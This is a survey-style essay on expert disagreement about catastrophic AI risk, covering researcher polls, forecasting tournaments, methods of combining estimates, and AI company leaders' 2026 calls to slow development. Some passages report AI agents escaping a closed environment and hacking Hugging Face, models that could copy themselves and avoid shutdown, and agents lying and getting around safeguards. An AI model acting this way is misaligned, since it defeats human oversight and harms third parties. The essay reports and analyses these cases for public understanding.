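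In another survey, which didn't ask for probabilities, 36% of respondents agreed that AI could plausibly produce a catastrophe this century "on the level of all-out nuclear war", according to IFLScience. Some of those who disagreed said they would have agreed with less extreme wording. This 36% can't be compared directly with the 5%, because a person who thinks a disaster has a 5% chance may or may not call it plausible.

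The median for extinction was also 5% in 2016, and in 2022 it was 5% on two versions of the question and 10% on a third. It hardly moved while the technology changed a great deal. Respondents' forecasts of AI progress did change. In the 2022 survey they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060, and in the 2023 survey by 2047. Perhaps researchers never thought the danger depended much on when such machines arrived. Or many people may write "5%" when they consider something unlikely but don't want to rule it out.

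The median estimate is 5%, but researchers don't agree on that figure. According to Field, roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% or more.

### Dietterich's objection

Dietterich, who had also been president of AAAI, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He argues that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming headline. He also doubts that most respondents analyzed the risks carefully before answering.

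Other researchers criticized the AI Impacts survey for different reasons. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that AI Impacts had not included the main conferences on AI ethics. Critics also noted that some of AI Impacts' money came from funders who had supported campaigns about AI's existential risks.

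Grace replied that researchers' views on existential risk deserved at least one survey, but that this shouldn't exclude other concerns. AI Impacts adds that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end.

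The objection that the question assumes machines of a certain capability applies to only one of the four wordings. The other three refer to "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems" without saying how capable they will be, and their medians were no lower, so the assumption did not produce the 5% figure. Dietterich's doubt about the quality of the answers is harder to dismiss, and AI Impacts largely shares it. It calls the forecasts rough estimates and says individual researchers must, on average, be fairly inaccurate because their answers vary so widely.

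AI Impacts defends the survey on more modest grounds. People had often assumed that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, which would have been a strong reason for reassurance if true. The survey is good evidence that they were wrong.

Dietterich's refusal also illustrates non-response bias, which distorts results when people with certain views are less likely to reply. With a 15% response rate, the bias could in principle be huge. If every researcher who did not reply would have given a figure below 5%, fewer than 8% of those invited would have given 5% or more, rather than half.

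A bias that large is unlikely. If only 30% of all the researchers would have answered 5% or more, they would have had to be 2.3 times as likely to reply as everyone else to make up half of the respondents. The differences in response rate that AI Impacts could measure were smaller. Women replied at about 66% of the overall rate, and people who had been undergraduates in Asia at 84%. Only about a tenth of respondents said they were particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had given the subject little or no thought, the median answer was still 5%.

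### Why only 3% named existential risk

A team at University College London got what looks like the opposite result in the summer of 2024. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 randomly chosen authors of AI papers. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories by hand. The most common worries were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Only 3% of respondents named existential risk.

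AI Impacts criticises this survey for a response rate of 4%, whereas O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%. Both figures are right, because the higher one counts the 7,595 people who started the survey and the lower one matches the 4,260 whose answers the team analysed. At either rate, non-response could have distorted this survey's results at least as much as the other survey's.

The two findings are compatible because the surveys measured different things. A researcher may think there is a 5% chance that AI will cause extinction and also be almost certain that criminals will use it for fraud. If every researcher thought this way, the median risk in the AI Impacts survey would be 5%, and everyone in the UCL survey could name malicious use, rather than extinction, as their main worry.

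The 3% also depends on how the UCL team defined its categories. Aligning or controlling AI came up in 4% of answers, superintelligent or sentient systems in 2%, and the loss of human agency in 1%. These groups may overlap, because an answer could belong to up to three categories, so at most about 10% of respondents named something close to the danger that AI Impacts asked about. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, also says that the 3% is incomplete.

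Still, the UCL result is some reason to take the 5% less seriously. Someone who had concluded after careful thought that humanity had a one-in-20 chance of extinction would probably name that as their greatest worry. In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers said AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Many of those who write "5%" may therefore not hold that view very firmly.

The AI Impacts data suggest the same. Respondents who had barely considered smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, which eases the concern about non-response bias. But their answers are weak evidence about AI because they had given the question so little thought. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or slightly higher figures, and their answers deserve more weight.

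O'Donovan and colleagues reject asking researchers for such probabilities, because doing so treats researchers as having special knowledge of the future and hides their uncertainty. Their own question also limits the answers, because it asks for one worry and so can't measure how seriously people take their second or third. Of their respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, so the survey provides relatively little evidence about the views of the people building the most advanced systems.

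### Does knowledge raise concern, or concern lead to knowledge?

Researchers might be unworried because they don't know the arguments for worrying. To test this, Field surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students, of the 1,090 invited. Field asked how well they knew "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals were. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well.

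Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The gap was larger for "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people. Among respondents who knew that term, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of those who didn't.

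Field suggests that ignorance may explain some of the scepticism. Causation may also run the other way, with people who already worry about AI reading about its dangers and learning the vocabulary.

Part of the survey was an experiment that could help separate the two. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention extinction. If researchers were unworried mainly because nobody had shown them the arguments, the warnings should have raised their concern. Opinions moved slightly in that direction, but not enough to rule out chance. This is weak evidence against the ignorance explanation, because only 87 people reached the final part, about 22 per text, and a short excerpt does not make anyone an expert.

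The makeup of the sample is a more specific reason to suspect that concern came before familiarity with the terms. About 9% of the respondents were AI safety researchers, and most of those came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. People tend to join such a programme because they are already worried, and they learn the terms there. The safety researchers averaged 1.6 on a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.3. A small group with views that far from the rest could produce a good part of the overall correlation.

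Both processes probably occur. It would be more informative to teach the arguments to researchers who had not chosen to study them, such as everyone on a compulsory course, and measure their concern before the course and several months after it.

In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought such risks were overstated. At least a fifth of the sample must therefore have held both views. The two views are consistent, since a person can think that public discussion exaggerates a danger and still want somebody to work on it.

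### Groups chosen for their interest in the danger

People who work on AI safety give much higher estimates. In February 2026 the organisers of a small summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%.

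The median is five times the usual AI Impacts figure, but selection alone could explain the gap. Suppose everyone in the field had fixed opinions, and only the 40% or so who put the risk at 10% or more went to work on AI safety. The median among safety workers would then be well above 10%, even though none of them knew anything their colleagues did not. The question's wording may also have raised the figure, because some attendees counted futures in which people had lost control but did not fare badly. One of them put extinction itself below 10%.

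Deference could also have affected the results. The organisers had circulated memos by attendees, including some by prominent people who wanted more work on the danger that a small group would use AI to seize power. In the survey, 43 of the 59 said this danger should get more resources. One critic objected that inviting like-minded people, giving them the leaders' memos and then polling them mostly amplifies existing voices. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were most prominent.

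Attendees did not agree much about the size of the risk, so there was little agreement for deference to explain. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. If they had simply copied a few leading thinkers, their estimates should have been closer together. They did agree that the risk was large enough to work on, but that belief was roughly the reason they were invited.

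How participants are selected matters just as much in studies of narrower groups. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This group is not comparable to the 2009 panel, which was more sceptical. The interviewers had invited 182 people. Of those who accepted, seven had published on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own successors. Eight came from related conference workshops, and ten came through personal contacts and recommendations.

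The interviewers asked participants to suggest people who would disagree with them, and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The company researchers may know more about what the newest systems can do, but people who expect explosive growth may also be keener to work at those companies, and the interviews can't establish how much each explains the difference.

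The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes a larger study, in which 272 experts from industry, academia, government and the community judged AI to be a severe threat to national security, the financial sector and information technology. MIT Sloan, whose researchers helped run the study, says the experts rated catastrophic risks far above the levels safety standards normally tolerate. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. This helps people correct mistakes, but it also makes their answers more alike, so close agreement at the end is weaker evidence than the same agreement at the start.

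### Support for slowing down

In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Sandle presents this as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. That July, Hsiao had reported in *AI researchers urge international safeguards* that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked for an international framework that could slow development.

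A majority for "slowing or stopping" combines people who want a few months' delay with people who want a permanent ban, and does not show how dangerous either group thinks AI is. The majority could also reflect who chose to reply. If researchers who favoured a slowdown were twice as likely to reply as those who opposed it, 55% support among respondents would mean that only about 38% of the researchers invited favoured one.

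### The consensus that scaling would not be enough

Events can test opinions about what AI will be able to do, and one of those opinions came close to a consensus. AAAI surveyed 475 people for a report in 2025 and asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% called this unlikely or very unlikely. Similarly, only 27% of Field's respondents agreed that existing methods of machine learning could produce AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

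The 2009 panel had doubted recursive self-improvement. In November 2026, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer wrote in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that the leading systems had become able enough at programming, mathematics, research and sustained independent work to make it seem plausible. AI companies are starting to pursue it.

The 76% were not strictly wrong, because people disagree about when a system counts as AGI and how much of the recent progress counts as scaling up the approaches of 2025. But an outsider who had taken their view as a reason to expect AI to stall before it could do research would have been badly misled. The large number of respondents would have done little to prevent this, since they had all learned from the same earlier systems and disappointments.

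In Field's sample, safety researchers were the most inclined to think that existing methods could produce AGI, averaging 3.6 out of 5, compared with 2.4 for academics and 2.3 for people in industry. Developments so far have supported their view. But the sample included very few safety researchers, and being right about what AI will be able to do doesn't make someone right about whether it will be dangerous.

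The failed expectation also means that outsiders can take less reassurance from the older surveys. In the UCL study, only 5% of researchers who considered AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, but that was about five times the share among those who did not consider it inevitable. Some of the calm that researchers expressed in 2024 therefore depended on a belief about capabilities that has become much harder to hold.

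## When experts argue and still disagree: AI forecasting contests

People who answer surveys usually spend a few minutes on each question and never have to defend their answers. They might disagree less if they spent months arguing with people who held the opposite view. The US-based Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has organised two such arguments about whether AI will wipe out humanity. Both times, the two sides finished almost as far apart as they had started.

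### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years, and experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to produce good estimates that both groups could accept.

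The participants worked through four stages over four months, making forecasts, explaining them to their online teams and revising them. FRI could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so it tried rewarding participants for writing persuasive explanations and for predicting one another's forecasts accurately.

| Median chance of human extinction by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
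| From AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| From nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| From any cause | 6% | 1% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires. They think people instead looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no result would arrive to prove them wrong. As support, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. But anyone who expects AI to become dangerous late and suddenly would forecast the same way, even without this bias.

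The format probably made agreement harder. One participant recalled, in a comment on the announcement, that their team had about a dozen members, mostly with anonymous usernames, and that replies often took more than a week. Another wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject.

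The two groups differed in more than expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that gives extinction risks high priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Some of the disagreement about AI may therefore have been about how fragile the world is, which arguments about AI were unlikely to settle.

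### What the first results showed

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and the experts 8.6%. Across that result and three standard tests of AI models, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

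On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome a probability 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. Faster progress in language models caused all four surprises, so together they are little more evidence that the experts understood AI better than one would be alone. If the four had been independent, multiplying the ratios would give about 65, which would be strong evidence.

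The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also further off on the cost of green hydrogen. Perhaps they expected faster progress in technology generally, and it happened in AI. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

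FRI had hoped to use accuracy on short-run questions to judge whose long-run estimates to trust. But the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. An outsider therefore can't dismiss either the worried or the unworried as bad forecasters.

Even a clear correlation would have been hard to interpret. Individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly, whereas forecasting extinction means predicting a break in the trend. The same difficulty applies to AI forecasters. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. Nobody yet knows how well their skill carries over to less ordinary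 questions, such as what would happen if some other event came first.

### Eight weeks with the other side

One complaint about the tournament was that many participants knew little about the arguments on AI beforehand and had to learn them alongside a dozen other subjects. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes another attempt, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran in April and May 2023 with AI as the only subject. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists had recommended the concerned group. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, the size of the gap between the groups doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

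For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and debated in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for their continued disagreement.

| Median chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
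|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

An existential catastrophe here meant human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. Even that small change had little to do with the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to take notice of AI risk after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model.

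The participants also searched for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change somebody's estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of how much a useful crux might move one person. Someone who puts the risk at 25% thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer will be yes, which would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and an 80% chance that it will be no, which would raise it to 29.7%. The two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, must average 25%, because anyone who expected the answer to lower their estimate on average should have lowered it already.

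One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities would find a model that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration. If no such model were found, the concerned group would be reassured, because AI would have progressed for several more years without these abilities appearing. Yet learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

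Other questions mattered mostly to one side, so evidence that persuaded one group might not persuade the other. The concerned group wanted to know how research on aligning AI with human intentions would turn out. The sceptics were more interested in whether new lethal technologies would appear and whether AI systems would do harm in pursuit of power. Commonly debated subjects, such as AI's near-term economic effects, would change few minds on either side.

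For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because people would take such a change as a sign of important new evidence. But if everyone is waiting for respected colleagues to change their minds first, each group has fewer independent opinions than members.

### Where the disagreement lies

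The sceptics and the concerned group gave similar odds, 90% and 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would follow: how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

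The two groups' estimates were much closer for the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. This comparison changes both the period and the list of outcomes, so it does not show that the groups disagreed only about timing. If the sceptics' 30% were a constant risk of extinction over the thousand years, it would come to nearly 3% by 2100, far above the 0.12% they gave. They must have expected most of the danger to come after 2100, to be less severe than extinction, or both.

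The disagreement rested on different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in arguments with many theoretical steps. Nothing that happens by 2030 is likely to establish which starting point suits AI better, which may be why the cruxes did so little to narrow the disagreement.

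### The expert panel in 2026

Since 2025 FRI has regularly collected forecasts from computer scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel's members don't debate one another, but their forecasts show how their views change as events unfold.

In spring 2026 LEAP repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade and 8 the technology of a century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups had roughly halved in nine months. On some questions the superforecasters expected faster progress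 than the experts did. For example, they thought AI would manage eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while the experts said 2030.

These forecasts may still have been too cautious. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

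Mathematics produced a clearer surprise. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. Each of these seven famous problems carries a million-dollar prize, and mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years. In September 2026, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the problem about the equations of fluid flow, which some 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. Some forecasters gave low figures because the rules require a wait of at least two years before a prize is awarded, so the 10% was partly a forecast about the timing of the award. But superforecasters and the public had given figures similar to the experts', so all three groups made the same mistake even though they agreed.

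According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, a survey's combined forecast for 2025 was about right on AI's test scores, too low on companies' revenue growth, and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

LEAP has also tried to separate disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about how dangerous it would then be. In May and June, for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it asked its panel for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. Panelists answered separately for slow progress, where AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and for rapid progress, where it matched or surpassed the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

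| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If two people accept these figures for 2100 and disagree only about speed, their estimates will differ by at most a factor of five, even if one is certain of slow progress and the other of rapid progress. Most of a 170-fold gap like the one in the 2023 study must therefore come from disagreement about what capable AI would do and how people would respond. The panel's explanations fit this. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before a very large one happened.

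Experts and superforecasters disagreed less about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Since the superforecasters were the more pessimistic group here, their low 2022 estimates of extinction risk did not come from a general confidence that AI is safe.

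Some LEAP figures need careful reading because of how LEAP asks its questions. It once asked panellists what percentage of the panel would eventually describe progress as "rapid", then reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But a panellist who was sure that progress would be moderate could still answer 23% if they expected that share of the panel to call it rapid. FRI corrected the report after a reader pointed this out, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

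### What an average hides

Suppose one group of experts puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 20%, after seeing the same evidence. At least one group is badly wrong. If the evidence supports 2%, the first group's estimate is 20 times too low and the second's is 10 times too high.

The simple average of the two groups' forecasts is about 10%, which neither group believes. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, another common method, gives 1.6%. The median is even less stable, because it depends on who was invited. It would be 0.1% on a panel with 12 members from the first group and 10 from the second, and 20% if those numbers were reversed. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median made short-run forecasts considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. That method works when errors scatter around the truth, but there is no reason to expect it to work when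 people split into two groups with very different forecasts.

An outsider who thinks each group is equally likely to be right can reasonably use 10% for an urgent decision. But they should revise that estimate differently from a 10% that everyone accepts after years of measurement. A finding that is three times as likely if the second group is right would raise the outsider's estimate to 15%, and a decisive finding would move it to 20% or 0.1%. Publishing only the average hides how much we could gain by finding out which group is wrong.

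Climate science has a more informative way of reporting disagreement. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how authors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change meet repeatedly and try to agree by discussing reasons instead of voting. If they can't agree, they can set out the alternative interpretations, express their uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical ranges, and attach comments from dissenting authors and reviewers.

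The nearest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, led 96 experts in writing the 2025 edition, with advisers nominated by 30 countries and several international bodies. Bommasani calls it the best summary of the evidence available to policymakers, but points out that it aims to summarise research and identify existing consensus. It was not meant to bring opponents to a common view. A reader who learns from such a summary that experts disagree can't tell whether they would remain divided after hearing each other out. FRI's two projects are useful because they suggest that many would still disagree.

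### What persistent disagreement is evidence of

Experts' failure to agree offers little reassurance, because if a real danger would have convinced everyone by now, a clear absence of danger should have too. Suppose experts would still be divided 70% of the time if the danger were high and 80% of the time if it were low. An outsider who started with a 20% estimate of the chance of high danger should then lower it to only about 18% on learning that experts are divided.

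Scientists also often take a long time to agree about dangers that turn out to be real. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI's future, notes that Svante Arrhenius first estimated how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet in 1896, about eighty years before there was anything like a scientific consensus. Science's strict standards for what counts as established keep out many errors but delay agreement. The blog argues that AI is changing too quickly for this process to keep up easily, but that rapid progress may also produce evidence more quickly. There are already thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards.

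Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think the disagreement shows that AI is an immature science, because experts in a mature field do not differ this much about how a machine works. Immaturity usually suggests safety, since physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter could not have built an atomic bomb. But they think AI is different because companies can train ever more capable systems without understanding how those systems work inside. They accept that disagreement doesn't prove their case, and they recommend judging the arguments directly.

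The tournament gives some reason to doubt that the immaturity of AI science explains the whole gap. Physicists have understood nuclear weapons for decades, yet the experts' median estimate of extinction from nuclear war was 7.4 times the superforecasters', close to the 7.9 times for AI. The gap in percentage points was much larger for AI. Much of the disagreement about both risks may concern how governments behave in a crisis and whether any disaster could kill everyone, which better computer science would not resolve. Yudkowsky and Soares have a stronger case on the narrower question of what goals an AI system will develop, because the sceptics and the concerned group disagreed about it and a mature science should be able to answer it.

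Alternatively, asking for a single probability may make the disagreement look larger or clearer than it is. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates this with a die. You have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. You are certain of only one star, so the evidence for rolling a star, which Lohn calls Belief, is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility of rolling one is 4/6. Based on the sides you have seen, a reasonable probability is 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures your ignorance.

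Lohn proposes that experts divide their confidence into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance. The implied probability is C ÷ (C + N), which excludes ignorance. The sceptics' initial 0.1% could then come from C = 0.0005 and N = 0.4995, with ignorance of 0.5. The concerned group's 25% could come from the same C, with N = 0.0015 and ignorance of 0.998. Then both groups would see equally little evidence for a catastrophe, but would differ over how much evidence there is against one.

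This is only a mathematical possibility, and Lohn doesn't think it describes the two groups. The concerned participants gave positive reasons to expect a catastrophe, so their C was probably higher, but nobody asked them the extra questions that would settle it. Lohn suggests that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome. That seems worthwhile, since someone who says 25% after studying strong evidence on both sides is telling a government something different from someone who says it because they know almost nothing.

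Other evidence also suggests that people's estimates of small probabilities are easily changed. In a public survey connected with the tournament, a change of format lowered people's estimates of the probability of extinction nearly a million-fold. An FRI employee, commenting on the announcement, expected a weaker effect on the tournament's participants, because superforecasters are used to probabilities and most of the experts had already formed views, but FRI had not tested this.

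Lohn's alternative also has problems, which Lohn acknowledges. Experts would still have to put numbers on things they don't know, and they have less practice at this than at estimating probabilities. The result also depends heavily on how an analyst combines their answers. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. Their combined Belief in a catastrophe is 32% if they assign the remainder to ignorance, but only 3% or 4%, depending on the combination rule, if they assign it to there being no catastrophe.

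## September 2026: AI company leaders call for a slower pace

Experts still disagreed about AI's dangers in 2026, but within nine hours on one Saturday that September, the leaders of four rival AI companies publicly agreed that the industry should slow down.

### From the employees' letter to the leaders' call

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was running broke out of a closed environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 28 July, employees of several competing companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automating AI research might make AI improve faster than people could understand or control it, and that competition discouraged companies from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

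The letter's website lists 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In a copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), 267 of the 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic soon endorsed the letter as companies.

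Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that on 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead regardless of the consequences "seems absurd" to anyone who grasps how much is at stake. Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw Coxon's posts. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet.

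On Saturday 12 September, at 10 a.m. Eastern time, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. At 11 a.m. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay pointed in the right direction but that the details needed work. The times of the replies are from *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

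### A recommendation without a number

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The second was that the Hugging Face attack had involved a large group of agents working together. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group with equally bad goals could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

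The essay proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Finally, their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

None of the four leaders gave a probability of disaster. Amodei wrote only that a takeover of the internet "could" become possible, and the other three did not say whether they agreed.

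They did not define "slow" either. Amodei ruled out a halt to training and wanted companies to take "adequate time" to make their models safe. Altman said progress should be slower than it otherwise could be, but nobody can observe how fast it would otherwise have been. Amodei set an upper limit, saying that democracies should not slow down by more than their companies' lead over China. Under that limit, someone who thinks the lead is only a few months would accept only a short delay, however dangerous they think AI is.

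The employees had agreed on even less. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they asked for tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary", so a researcher who saw no need for any delay in 2026 could have signed.

### The leaders who refused

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown three days after the essay. His main reason, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), was that companies already have an incentive to make agents safe, because people won't want to use agents that don't do what they ask. He added that Meta had delayed its own agent, Muse, over safety and security concerns without asking anyone else to wait. He has also told Axios that he worries more about a few people or countries controlling AI than about the other risks under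 discussion.

Customers can punish a company whose product disobeys them, but they have less reason to complain about an agent that serves them well and harms someone else. Also, the Hugging Face attack came from agents that OpenAI had not yet sold.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called safety an engineering problem that companies can solve under existing law. Hong's (2026) *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* quotes him as giving "a 0% chance" that 2030 will be the end of the world. The other leaders gave no such probability. Taken literally, his estimate allows no chance that his reasoning is mistaken. It also doesn't answer Amodei, who forecast damage to the internet rather than extinction.

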